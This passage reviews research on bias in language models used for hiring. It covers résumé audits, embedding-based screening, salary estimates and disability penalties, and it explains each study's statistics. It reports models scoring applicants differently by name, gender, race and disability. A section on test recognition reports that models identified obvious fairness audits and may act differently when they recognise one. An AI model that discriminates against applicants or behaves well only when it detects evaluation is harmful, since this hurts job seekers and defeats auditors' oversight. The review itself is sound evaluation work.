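The test measures how cleanly two sets of words separate, not how strong the association is. If all four scores in the example were a tenth as large, d would still be 1.7, because the spread would shrink with them. The test also uses no data about the workforce. Most nurses are women, and d alone cannot show whether the text overstates this.

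### Accurate, exaggerated and judgemental text

*The Silicon Ceiling* (Armstrong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) quotes US labour statistics in which women make up 90% of nursing assistants. Training text with the same proportion reflects the workforce, while text in which 99% are women exaggerates their share. A claim that women are naturally better at caring, or that caring takes little skill, is a value judgement that employment statistics cannot settle. These three cases need different evidence and probably different remedies, though people often call them all "bias in the data".

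Even if the training text accurately reflects the share of women among engineers, a model that learns this figure may rate a woman lower because of it when her application already shows all her qualifications, which would still be disparate treatment.

Measurements differ on whether models exaggerate the gender imbalances in their training text. In *How far can bias go?*, Thaler and colleagues (2024) compared the gender of people in various occupations in Dolma, the pretraining text of an early OLMo model, with that in the base model's output. The proportions in the output closely matched those in the text, but in every occupation women appeared less often in the output.

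Two years later, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found quite different results when they tested OLMo 3. They had the model write short narratives about workers without stating the worker's gender, used another model to classify each character's gender, and compared the results with 2025 labour statistics. For nearly all of the 84 occupations they checked, the share of women was higher in the base model's narratives than in the statistics. Post-training raised the share of women further.

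The order of the occupations was still conventional. Across all training stages, the odds that a secretary was a woman were about eight times those for an artist, while the odds for a carpenter were 0.006 times those for an artist. If 70% of the artists were women, about 1.4% of the carpenters would be. So a model can overstate the share of women in most jobs and still reproduce stereotypes about which jobs women do. The two studies do not strictly contradict each other, since Thaler and colleagues compared the model with its training text and Gadhia and colleagues compared it with the workforce. But a model does not necessarily exaggerate in men's favour just because its training text comes from the web.

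For prompts that stated the worker's gender, Gadhia and colleagues also used a classifier to rate how favourably each narrative portrayed the worker. The base model portrayed women slightly more favourably than men, by 0.2 standard deviations. At least in this model, occupation and education mattered much more than gender. Teachers, the most favourably portrayed, scored 2.15 standard deviations above mechanics, the least favourably portrayed, and a university education added about 0.54.

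### Women as younger than they are

Exaggeration is easier to measure for age because it can be checked against US census data, which show no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (*Nature*, 2025), Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan looked for such a difference in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos and in nine language models.

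The researchers began with 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", and had human coders judge the age and sex of the faces that Google Images returned. The women looked younger than the men, as they did in images from Wikipedia. For celebrities, the researchers used real birth dates and found that the women pictured were on average 6.5 years younger than the men on the film site IMDb, and 5.35 years younger in a set of celebrity pictures from Google. Those pictures may accurately show who becomes famous at what age, but they are misleading when a person or a model uses them as evidence about ordinary jobs such as accounting.

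The census comparison is the better evidence of distortion. Guilbeault and colleagues matched 867 categories to census occupations, but they compared ages by industry because the census does not publish age by both sex and occupation. In both production and services, women were older than men in every census year they examined, but men were older in Google's images of those industries. The age gap in the images was wider for occupations with higher status and pay, though the correlations were weak, around 0.1.

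Text had the same pattern. In GPT-2 Large, an open model OpenAI released in 2019, the more strongly a category was associated with men, the more strongly it was associated with old age (a correlation of 0.87). "Chairman of the board" was at the old, male end and "intern" at the young, female end. Eight other language models gave similar results.

The researchers also tested whether the images affect people. They randomly assigned 459 participants to search Google for pictures of occupations or, as a control, for unrelated things such as apples, then asked them to estimate the average age of people in each occupation. Compared with the control group, participants who had picked an image of a woman guessed 1.75 years younger, and those who had picked an image of a man guessed 0.64 years older. The article also reports a direct difference of 5.46 years between the two kinds of image, which is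 hard to reconcile with those figures. Participants also chose their own pictures, so someone who already thought of librarians as young women may have picked a picture of one. The study provides better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is.

### Predicting occupations from biographies

*Bias in Bios* looked beyond associations to a task that a recruiter's search tool might perform. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed the sentence stating each person's job and trained classifiers to predict the job from the rest of the biography. For each occupation, they then compared how often a classifier identified it correctly for women and for men.

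In the test data, 14.6% of the surgeons were women. The simplest classifier, which used only which words a biography contained, correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Among 1,000 surgeons, it would find about 80 of the 146 women and 606 of the 854 men. If a recruiter searched with this tool, women would make up only 11.6% of the actual surgeons on the resulting list. The classifier reduced men's share in the same way in occupations where most people are women.

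Removing first names and changing only pronouns and similar words altered between 4.6% and 12.2% of predictions, depending on the type of classifier. Of the female rappers whom the classifier identified as rappers only after the change, it had originally wrongly labelled 14.7% as models.

Deleting names and gendered words before training narrowed the gaps with almost no loss of accuracy, but did not close them. For the simplest classifier, the correlation between an occupation's share of women and women's advantage in being recognised fell from 0.85 to 0.74. A separate classifier could still predict the subject's gender from the stripped text up to 68% of the time, in a sample where chance was 50%. It could do so because words such as "husband", "mother" and "women" remained, and the occupation classifier relied more on "women" once the pronouns were removed.

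It is not clear how much of the remaining gap is unfair. Men and women in the same occupation may specialise differently or describe the same work in different words, and these explanations cannot be separated using the biographies alone. In a simulation by De-Arteaga and colleagues, only people whose occupation one classifier recognised went on to the next, and the minority gender's share shrank with each round.

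### Résumés that models write

A model that writes a résumé from little more than a name has to invent the career, which reveals what it associates with that name. Armstrong and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 only a name and the fact that the person was applying for a job in the United States. They used 32 names, four for each sex in each of four racial or ethnic groups, generated ten résumés per name and coded the results by hand.

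The women's résumés had about 16 months less work experience than the men's, and résumés with Asian names had about 18 months less than résumés with white names. Women's jobs also looked less senior, though that difference was not statistically significant. Most of the engineering and computing jobs went to men, especially Asian men, and most of the administrative and retail jobs went to women. No one with a Black name got an engineering job.

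The researchers had chosen names that were unlikely to suggest an immigrant. Even so, 15 of the 80 résumés with Asian names included education and work in Asia, and three with Hispanic names included education and work in Mexico. None with white or Black names included foreign experience. One Hispanic woman's résumé had a section stating that she held a green card.

Some of this resembles the real labour market, in which women hold 21.5% of software developer jobs. But that does not explain why Ms Cheng's résumé listed a university abroad. Women's résumés were suspected of having more gaps of six to twelve months, the length that might suggest maternity leave, but they had no more than men's did. Nearly all the gaps fell between internships, because GPT-3.5 made almost everyone a recent graduate. Every résumé listed a bachelor's degree, and 72% of the graduation dates were in 2018 or later.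 Some industries, including health care, manufacturing and transport, never appeared.

Guilbeault and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale in June 2024, when they had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for named applicants across 54 occupations. Because the prompt specified the occupation, women's concentration in certain jobs could not explain the results. The model still made women 1.6 years younger than men on average and gave them 0.9 years less relevant experience. When the prompt gave no name and let the model choose the applicant's gender, the men were on average 1.3 years older than the women.

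They then had the same model score the résumés out of 100. Older applicants got higher scores, and scores rose with age by about 0.04 points more per year for men than for women, a difference of 0.8 points over twenty years. Young women scored higher than young men. This is weak evidence about how the model treats age, because the older applicants could also have had more experience in their invented careers. A fair test would compare applicants of different ages with the same career.

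Newer work suggests that a name can affect how a model writes a résumé in ways no reader would notice. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba write résumés based on 30 real, anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company. They paired each profile with 40 names, split evenly between male and female and between German and Turkish. They then deleted the names from the résumés and made gendered job titles neutral. A simple classifier could still reliably identify the résumés written for women from small differences in which neutral synonyms the models chose. It was much worse at telling whether a résumé had been written for a Turkish or a German name.

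In *Bias in Bios*, the gender clues that remained could have come from real differences in people's careers. Leininger and colleagues used identical profiles, so the models added the clues. An employer that uses an LLM to summarise applicants and then hides their names may still pass on their gender to the next piece of software. Leininger and colleagues did not test whether that software would treat applicants differently as a result.

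A strong association in the training text, or in what a model writes, does not show that changing the name on an application would change who gets the interview. When GPT-3.5 writes a résumé from a name alone, it has almost nothing else to go on, but when it scores a finished résumé it also has the applicant's experience, so the association may have little left to add. Armstrong and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 score real résumés under the same 32 names, and the average differences between racial groups were roughly one point out of 100 or less. They note that the writing task exposed more and larger biases than the scoring task.

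## Experiments that change the name, race or gender on a résumé

Many teams have run correspondence experiments, or audits, with a model in place of the employer, and their results conflict. Some found a preference for white men, others a preference for women or Black applicants, and two of the most recent found no clear preference in the LLMs they tested. Any of these preferences is discrimination, even one that favours a group employers have historically turned away.

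### Matching résumés to vacancies

The most quoted figures come from embedding models. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) simulated screening by adding names to 554 résumés and having three embedding models, all derived from the LLM Mistral-7B, compare them with job descriptions in nine occupations. The first names signalled a Black man, a Black woman, a white man or a white woman. The surname was always Williams, which is shared by about as many Black Americans as white Americans.

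For each model and occupation, the researchers tested whether one group had significantly more résumés in the best-matching 10%. They ran 27 tests for race and 27 for gender. White names had the advantage in 85.1% of the race tests and Black names in 8.6%. Male names had the advantage in 51.9% of the gender tests and female names in 11.1%. Black men were the most disadvantaged, and did worse than white men in all 27 direct comparisons.

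These percentages count tests, so they do not measure how large the preference was. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the data for one of the models, looking at the 50 best-matching résumés from white and Black men. The lower selection rate divided by the higher averaged 0.763, and it was below the four-fifths threshold in 55% of cases. Chance could explain much of this. A program that picked 50 résumés at random from two equally large groups would get a ratio below 0.8 about 48% of the time, because the calculation always divides the lower rate by the higher. Chance probably matters less here, since copies of the same résumé tend to rank close together. Still, the 27 results in the same direction are better evidence of bias than the ratio is.

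The race result also depends on how common the names are. In the main test, the white names were about 5.5 times as common as the Black male names in Dolma, the public training text that Wilson and Caliskan used as a stand-in for Mistral's undisclosed text. They chose this ratio to match that of white to Black residents in the United States. When they repeated the test with white names that were only as common as the Black ones, the result reversed. Black names had the advantage in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%.

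So the models seem to respond partly to how familiar a name is. A system that favors common names would still reject more Black people if their names are rarer. But the cause may be different, because a model can handle a name badly when its training text contains few examples of it, even if the text contains nothing bad about the people who have it. Occupational stereotypes also explain the results poorly. Engineering was one of the three occupations in which female names did better, although women hold only about 15% of engineering jobs.

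### Scoring one applicant at a time

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 give each of about 361,000 invented résumés for 20 entry-level jobs a score out of 100. They drew the experience, education and skills at random from real-world distributions and assigned the names at random. Compared with résumés that had white men's names, those with Black women's names scored 0.38 points higher, those with white women's names 0.22 higher and those with Black men's names 0.30 lower.

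Averaged over both sexes, Black applicants scored only 0.07 points below white applicants, because the high scores of Black women offset most of the penalty for Black men. An audit that compared applicants only by race would almost have missed that penalty.

A gap of 0.3 points out of 100 is small, but it can affect who advances. GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so the gap would appear if about one Black man in sixteen lost five points and the rest lost nothing. An and colleagues calculated what would happen if an employer advanced everyone with at least 80 points, about 35% of applicants. Black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to advance than comparable white men, white women 1.4 points more likely and Black women 1.7 points more likely.

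The same team later tested four more models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In their VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the researchers report that all five models scored women higher and most scored Black men lower. They suggest that the training text may overrepresent certain views and that developers may have overcorrected for some biases, but their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

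In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used real application files, which are messier than invented résumés. The files came from 801 people who had applied for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, and included transcripts of their video interviews. The researchers first had GPT-3.5 rate the applicants from 1 to 5. If the district had advanced only those with a 5, Black and Hispanic applicants would have advanced more often than white applicants, but with a cut-off of 4, white applicants would have advanced more often. These estimates were imprecise, and the researchers could not tell from them whether the model was biased or the groups differed in qualifications.

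The researchers changed the names, pronouns and titles in each file to make eight versions, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rated them. The models rated women moderately higher than men and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. The differences were less than about a fifth of a standard deviation.

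GPT-3.5's preferences persisted when Gaebler and colleagues reworded the prompt, left out the interviews or told the model to follow EEOC guidelines. They also persisted when the researchers replaced the school district with a mostly white one in West Virginia, so the model was probably not just matching teachers to the district's pupils. The researchers estimated race and sex effects separately, so their averages could hide a penalty specific to Black men.

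*JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) also found a preference for women. Seven of ten LLMs were significantly biased against men in at least one industry, most of all in healthcare. Bias in a single industry is weak evidence of a general preference, but the direction agrees with the two larger experiments.

### Yes or no, across fourteen models

Gao and colleagues copied the 2022 employer experiment more closely. They took about 6,000 real entry-level vacancies and invented four pairs of applicants for each. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The researchers tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs each, showing them one applicant at a time and asking for a yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview.

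GPT-3.5 gave white applicants a yes 2.12 percentage points more often than Black applicants. In most of the 24,024 pairs, both applicants got the same answer, which gives no evidence of a preference. In the other 1,396, the discordant pairs, only one applicant got a yes. The white applicant got it in 953 of these pairs and the Black applicant in 443. The difference of 510 is 2.12% of all pairs.

McNemar's test measures how surprising such a split would be if race made no difference. Each discordant pair would then be like a coin toss, and 1,396 tosses should split close to 698 each way. With b and c for the two counts, the test computes

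χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 186

If the coins were fair, this number would exceed 3.84 only about one time in twenty, so a value of 186 practically rules out chance. The simple test assumes that the four pairs for each vacancy are unrelated. They are related, but the result held when Gao and colleagues accounted for this.

The table gives the results for seven of the models. "None" means that the gap was not statistically significant.

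| Model | Year | Race gap, in points | Gender gap, in points | Discordant pairs for race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 2.12 for white names | 1.92 for men | 1,396 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | None | 5.80 for women | 2,282 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 0.61 for Black names | 1.85 for women | 908 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 3.01 for Black names | 0.84 for women | 3,643 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women | 2,219 |
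| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | None | None | 1,775 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 1.60 for Black names | 0.67 for women | 1,406 |

Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names and four had no significant gap. Two of the nine results are marginal and are no longer significant after a correction for the number of models tested. Ten of the 12 later models tested for gender bias favoured women, and none favoured men.

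GPT-3.5's race gap is almost the same as the gap of 2.1 percentage points that Kline and colleagues measured among large US employers. But those employers contacted about a quarter of applicants, while GPT-3.5 approved 91%. When a model approves nearly everyone, it may be better to compare rejections, and GPT-3.5 rejected about 25% more Black applicants than white applicants.

Gao and colleagues describe their results as a reversal between generations of models, but their older generation is a single 2023 model, GPT-3.5. They hypothesise that post-training caused the change, and that it may first have pushed models past neutrality and later brought some of them back. They did not test any base models, though, and the later models also differ from GPT-3.5 in size and training text. Results differed even between two Llama models released four months apart. The one with 8 billion parameters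 favoured Black names by 3.01 points, and the one with 70 billion had no significant gap.

The name may affect individual applicants even when the gap between groups is near zero. GPT-5.4-mini had more discordant pairs than GPT-3.5, but they split almost evenly, 871 to 904. In a more extreme case, GPT-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, approved only 13% of applicants in the race experiment, and over 40% of those it approved had an otherwise identical twin whom it rejected. It approved 45% in the gender experiment, and Gao and colleagues do not explain the difference. Some of these differences may arise because the model gives different answers to the same application, which a single run cannot reveal.

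### How much a null result rules out

Part of the disagreement might come from how the models are questioned. In a 2026 study of charitable aid, Martin Lukk found that models favoured minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time but penalised some of these claimants when ranking appeals side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the same thing happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked four applications at a time.

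The researchers planned 36 tests, comparing Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white ones, and women with men, in three fields and three question formats. Even if the models had no preferences, about two of the 36 tests would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance. The researchers therefore used a stricter standard that accounts for the number of tests, and none of the 36 differences met it. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, Black applicants did 0.2 percentage points worse than white ones, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of gaps reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.5 points worse to 0.2 points better.

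Models rated Black job applicants 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, and four of the five models showed a difference in that direction. The confidence interval just excludes zero before the correction, so a very small preference for Black names may be real.

An experiment can also miss a disparity because it is too weak to detect it. To check for this, Vohra and Ravikiran added an artificial disadvantage of known size to the data and tried to recover it with their usual analysis. They estimated a disadvantage of 0.50 as 0.48, and one of 0.25 as 0.19. For 0.10 the estimate was 0.08, but its confidence interval included zero. The method can thus detect large disparities reliably but may miss small ones. They ran this check only on the triage rankings.

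For hiring, the stronger evidence comes from equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a gap larger than a chosen margin, where an ordinary test checks whether they rule out a gap of zero. Vohra and Ravikiran set the margin for rankings at 0.067 positions, the largest ranking gap in Lukk's study. Their first batch of hiring data was too small to rule out a penalty of that size. After adding 12,000 more places in ranked lists, they could rule out a penalty for Black applicants larger than 0.052 positions in a list of four. They decided to collect the extra data after seeing the first result, which weakens the evidence somewhat, but they had fixed the margin beforehand. Their lending and triage rankings could not rule out a penalty as large as the margin.

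The study makes a large average preference based on applicants' names unlikely for these five models with simple prompts. It does not show that the models are fair in general, because it has only 12 basic applications per field and signals race and sex only by name.

### Tests that models recognise

Employers in a correspondence experiment normally do not know they are being tested, but a model that sees four identical résumés under four names has a strong clue. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models such lists, allowed ties, and got a four-way tie every time. They later showed each model the request it had received and asked what it was for. When the models answered in their own words, they described 89% of these lists as a fairness or bias test. When they chose from five possible purposes, the figure was 100%.

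The models also tied every list in which the four otherwise identical applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and they described those lists as fairness tests just as often as the lists that varied race. They may be giving equal ranks to equal applications, or they may have a racial preference that they show only when they don't recognise a test. Either way, an obvious test is weak evidence of how a model ranks applicants who really differ.

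The researchers therefore disguised the comparison. They put names from different racial groups on applications of different quality, and rotated the names over many lists so that each group had strong and weak applications equally often. When asked an open-ended question, the models called only 2% of these lists fairness tests. When given the multiple-choice question, they called 70% fairness tests, but they also did so for 74% of similar lists with no racial contrast, so the question itself probably suggested the answer. The ranking results above come from the disguised lists, which makes it less likely that the models ranked applicants more fairly because they recognised a test.

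The order in which applicants were listed mattered about as much as any demographic trait. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic difference in the same rankings was 0.049. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance, so the data do not show that order matters more. Roy and colleagues had also found that the order of two résumés affects which one a model chooses. If an audit always listed the white applicant first, an order effect could therefore look like racial bias.

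Vohra and Ravikiran made a similar mistake in one of their checks. When they reworded the instructions, Black applicants seemed to lose 0.32 rating points, but the schedule had accidentally put Black names on weaker applications. Under the original instructions, those applications had averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for the ones with white names. In a comparison using the same applications, the effect was 0.01 points.

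### Salaries, and names versus wording

A model that advances men and women equally often might still suggest different salaries for them. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 public résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for each version in two roles, ordinary recruiter and senior HR expert. The average estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year.

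The versions differed in more than the name. The female version of one résumé belonged to a Mrs Emily Walker, with the pronouns she/her, and described her as "understanding" and a "people manager". In the male version she became Mr Ryan Allen, who was "technical" and a "technical lead". Both had held the same jobs and had the same qualifications. To find out which of the cues mattered, the researchers took 300 of the résumés and also made mixed versions, with a man's name and pronouns on the female-coded wording and the reverse. Four of the models estimated salaries for these. The results for the ordinary recruiter show how the two effects add up:

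| Model | Male name, title and pronouns | Male-coded wording | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

In the role of senior HR expert, only Llama gave a significantly higher estimate, by 1.99%, because of the name, title and pronouns. The male-coded wording raised the estimate for all four models in both roles.

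The effect of the name, title and pronouns is plainly disparate treatment, but the effect of the wording is harder to judge. "Technical lead" may suggest a better-paid job than "people manager", and a woman who used the male-coded words would gain from them too. If women's applications tend to use the less rewarded words, the result is closer to disparate impact, and an employer would have to show that the words are relevant to the job. The experiment cannot show how often women's applications use those words, because a language model wrote the lists of phrases and Keita and colleagues did not check them with human raters.

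Racial differences in salary varied from model to model and are hard to interpret, because in a check on the finished résumés the models identified only 8% of the white versions as white and mostly answered that they could not tell. The salary gaps also may not hold for the models that employers use now, since OpenAI has retired GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and the Llama and Mistral models are small.

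### Newer models, and answers that change by themselves

In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) tested two OpenAI models from autumn 2026, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. The models scored 572 real CVs for 11 jobs, with and without an added line that stated the applicant's gender, ethnicity or region of origin, or gave a name that suggested it. The added line had no statistically significant effect on either model's scores or ranks.

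Before adding anything, the researchers scored the unchanged CVs seven times and averaged the scores to make a reference shortlist of five CVs for each job. A typical run left out 18% of the shortlisted CVs with GPT-6.1 Sol and 30% with GPT-6 Luna, partly because the models often gave several CVs the same score.

A single run can easily mislead because the results vary so much at random. Running GPT-6 Luna again without changing the CVs replaced nearly a third of its top five. Adding "Ethnicity: White" pushed out 39% of the shortlisted CVs, and adding "Ethnicity: Asian" pushed out half. The experiment cannot show whether the remaining difference is bias.

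The same instability could hide a small bias. Ul Haq and colleagues also tested JEV, a model that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. JEV's scores hardly changed between runs, which made very small effects detectable. It scored women 0.12 to 0.16 points out of 100 higher than men, and Black applicants 0.20 to 0.24 points higher than white ones. The estimates for GPT-6 Luna were similar in size, but its scores varied about eight times as much between runs. The results for the two GPT models are therefore compatible with either no bias or a small one. The name tests used only two names for most groups, and the study did not cover disability or age.

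### Why the audits disagree

A model's generation explains some of the disagreement, but not all of it. Audits of 2026 models mostly found small gaps or none, yet GPT-3.5 alone produced four different patterns. It favoured white and male names in yes-or-no decisions, women over men and white men over Black men in scores out of 100, women and minorities in ratings of teachers, and men in salary estimates. OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5, but studies of the same version also disagree. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two résumé studies of the same dated version, one that found extensive racial and gender bias and one that found neither.

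The task probably matters too. An embedding model compares texts without evaluating a person, so whatever an LLM learns in post-training about treating people equally may have little effect on it. Questions about salary also differ from questions about suitability because women earn less than men on average. A model that has learned this accurately may predict lower pay for a woman even if it rates her as equally qualified.

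The results for GPT-4o-mini show that a difference in gender cues can be mistaken for a difference between tasks. The model favoured women by 1.85 points in callbacks and men by about 1% in salaries, but only the salary experiment varied gendered wording. That wording produced the salary advantage for men, which disappeared when Keita and colleagues changed only the name, title and pronouns.

Audits also differ on which cues matter most. Kitahara and Yamaguchi found that an explicit statement of the applicant's race or gender had the largest effect. For JEV, names had slightly larger effects than explicit statements. A name also carries other information, such as social class or how common the name is, and name frequency was enough to reverse the result for embedding models.

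The evidence on prompts is just as mixed. Rewording the instructions made little difference in the studies by Gaebler and colleagues and by Vohra and Ravikiran. The content of the job advertisement mattered more in Kitahara and Yamaguchi's study, where the models gave women lower scores when the advertisement used words like "competitive". Words about cooperation partly offset this drop. Details about the employer can matter too. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which models favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points once the prompt included realistic context. Most of these audits left out such context.

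## Why unusual candidates score low: disability, dialect and broken careers

An auditor can test hiring software for bias by changing only the name on an application. Disability, dialect and an interrupted career are harder to isolate because they change the application's contents, such as a scholarship for deaf students, a verb form in a recorded interview or a four-year gap between jobs. Software can score these candidates lower even if its training data contain nothing hostile about them.

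### Excellence as resemblance

Suppose an employer describes each candidate with three numbers from 0 to 1, for skill, an unbroken career and the usual degree for the job. Its best past employees average (0.9, 1, 1), and it scores new candidates by their cosine similarity to this average, as embedding models do when comparing a résumé with a vacancy. The calculation divides by the length of each list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

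Candidate A, represented by (0.7, 1, 1), is less skilled than the past stars but has the same conventional career. Candidate B, represented by (1, 0, 0), is more skilled than the past stars' average but has a long career gap and no degree.

A: (0.9 × 0.7 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 1) / (√2.81 × √2.49) = 2.63 / 2.65 ≈ 0.99

B: (0.9 × 1) / (√2.81 × 1) = 0.90 / 1.68 ≈ 0.54

Someone with no skill at all, an unbroken career and the usual degree would score 0.84 and still finish far ahead of B.

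This scorer is simplified and does not describe any product. Real embeddings contain thousands of numbers, none of them labelled "unbroken career". But the example shows that a resemblance score can penalise career gaps without evidence that people with gaps do worse. The past stars may all have had unbroken careers because the employer never hired anyone else. In that case, a model trained to tell good employees from bad ones would learn nothing about gaps from the employer's records. The resemblance score would still penalise B, because it marks candidates down for differing from past stars, whether or not the difference is linked to poor performance.

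Human recruiters do something similar. Kitahara and Yamaguchi summarise 2012 research by the sociologist Lauren Rivera, who found that recruiters at elite professional firms favoured candidates who shared their leisure activities, cultural references and manner. The firms thought of this as organisational fit, and Rivera called it cultural matching. A model trained on those firms' hires would also learn to favour candidates who shared the recruiters' hobbies.

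### Few examples of a rare profile

Unusual candidates can also score low because a model has seen so few of them. A sensible statistical model does not trust a small sample, so it pulls the estimate for a rare profile towards the overall average. One simple way to do this is

estimate = (successes + m × overall success rate) / (people + m)

where m sets how strong the pull is. Take an overall success rate of 30% and m = 20. If 300 of 400 people with a common profile succeeded, the estimate is 306/420, or 73%. If 3 of 4 people with a rare profile succeeded, which is the same proportion, the estimate is 9/24, or 37.5%. An employer with a cut-off at 50% will advance the first kind of candidate and reject the second.

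Pulling the estimate toward the average is reasonable, since three successes out of four could easily be luck. It can also help candidates with rare profiles. If none of the four had succeeded, their estimate would be 25%, while a common profile with no successes in 400 would get about 1%. Rare profiles therefore end up near the middle. But an employer that interviews only the top tenth will miss the good candidates among them. The bonus for uncertainty that Li and colleagues tested works against this.

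Disabled candidates are especially vulnerable to both problems because disabilities vary so much. *ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025) cites the accessibility researcher Shari Trewin's point that machine-learning models often treat disability as an outlier. Disabilities also differ from one another, so there is no single pattern for a model to learn. *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025) quotes a definition, based on job listings at Meta, Google and Amazon, that covers migraine, coeliac disease, past cancer, dyslexia, blindness, missing limbs and many other conditions.

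If 100 of an employer's 1,000 records belong to disabled people with 20 different conditions, the model has an average of five people per condition. It could pool all 100, but the records of people with migraine are very little help in assessing a blind applicant. Splitting the records further by sex or race leaves almost none in each group. Yet Whittaker and colleagues, quoted by Phutane and colleagues, argued in 2019 that research on AI bias cannot treat disability separately, because it interacts with other kinds of disadvantage. Most employers could not analyse their records this way anyway, because applicants rarely state a disability on their application materials.

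### A stronger CV that ranked lower

*Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment on disability. The researchers started with the real CV of one of their team, a disabled graduate student in computer science. They then made a second version with four extra items that each named a disability: a finalist place for a leadership award, a $2,000 scholarship, a seat on a panel and membership of a student association. These items made up less than 7% of the CV and made it objectively stronger.

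GPT-4 then ranked the two CVs for a student research job at a large software company. The researchers repeated this ten times for each of six versions of the extra items.

| Disability named in the extra items | Times the stronger CV came first, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| "Disability" in general | 5 |
| Blindness | 5 |
| Depression | 2 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 |
| Deafness | 1 |
| Autism | 0 |

The stronger CV came first in 15 of 60 comparisons. Random choice would have put it first about 30 times, and a competent recruiter would have done so all 60 times. The article's text gives the figure as 15 of 70, but its table lists 60. The other ten comparisons were between two copies of the plain CV.

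GPT-4 was inconsistent. When it compared the two identical copies, it declared a tie only seven times out of ten. Random error of that kind would move the result towards 30, though, not down to 15. Glazko and colleagues also checked that extra awards unrelated to disability did not lower a CV's rank.

GPT-4's written reasons for its rankings resemble the outlier problem. It mentioned diversity work far more often, and research, experience and industry less often, when describing the CVs with four lines of disability items than when describing those without, although the research and work history were the same. It criticised one student for a narrow research focus on "AI for cerebral palsy", which the student had never worked on. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced the ranking.

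The experiment used one CV, one job and one model that is now several generations old, and ten trials per condition are too few to show that a CV mentioning autism fares worse than one mentioning blindness. But applicants do face the choice of whether to list disability-related items. Some of the researchers had been advised to leave them off their own CVs, which would have helped with GPT-4.

### The cost of not answering

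Many application forms ask about disability and let the applicant decline to answer. Kamruzzaman and Kim asked five small models, including GPT-4o-mini, to pick one candidate from each set of three with the same name, sex, race and qualifications. One candidate had said they had a disability, one had said they did not, and one had declined to answer. The researchers chose 16 occupations in which disabled and non-disabled people are about equally likely to work, so that a model could not base its choice on a real difference in who does the job.

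All five models picked the candidate with no disability most often, in every occupation. Llama and Mistral preferred the candidate who declined to answer the disability question over the one who disclosed a disability, but GPT-4o-mini picked the candidate who declined least often. A disabled applicant who wants to answer truthfully is therefore at a disadvantage whether they disclose or decline, and which choice is worse depends on the model the employer uses.

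Forcing a model to choose between otherwise identical people magnifies small preferences, because the model has no other basis for choosing and cannot declare a tie. Employers also tend to collect this answer separately from the CV, to monitor diversity, and have no good reason to give it to a model that is choosing candidates. The experiment is best read as a warning against doing so.

When both candidates in a pair disclosed a disability and only their sex differed, most of the models clearly preferred the woman. So the same models can favour women and penalise disabled people, and an audit limited to sex would have missed the penalty for disability.

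### What models write about disabled candidates

Phutane and colleagues studied the language models use about applicants rather than the choices they make. They had six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5, write conversations in which two hiring managers discuss an applicant for a job as a teacher or a software developer. The models wrote 2,820 conversations about 47 applicant profiles, which combined blindness, cerebral palsy or autism with different genders, nationalities and castes. The researchers then used another model, which they had checked against their own labels, to detect eight kinds of objectionable remark, such as doubting a blind person's competence or valuing someone mainly for the company's diversity figures.

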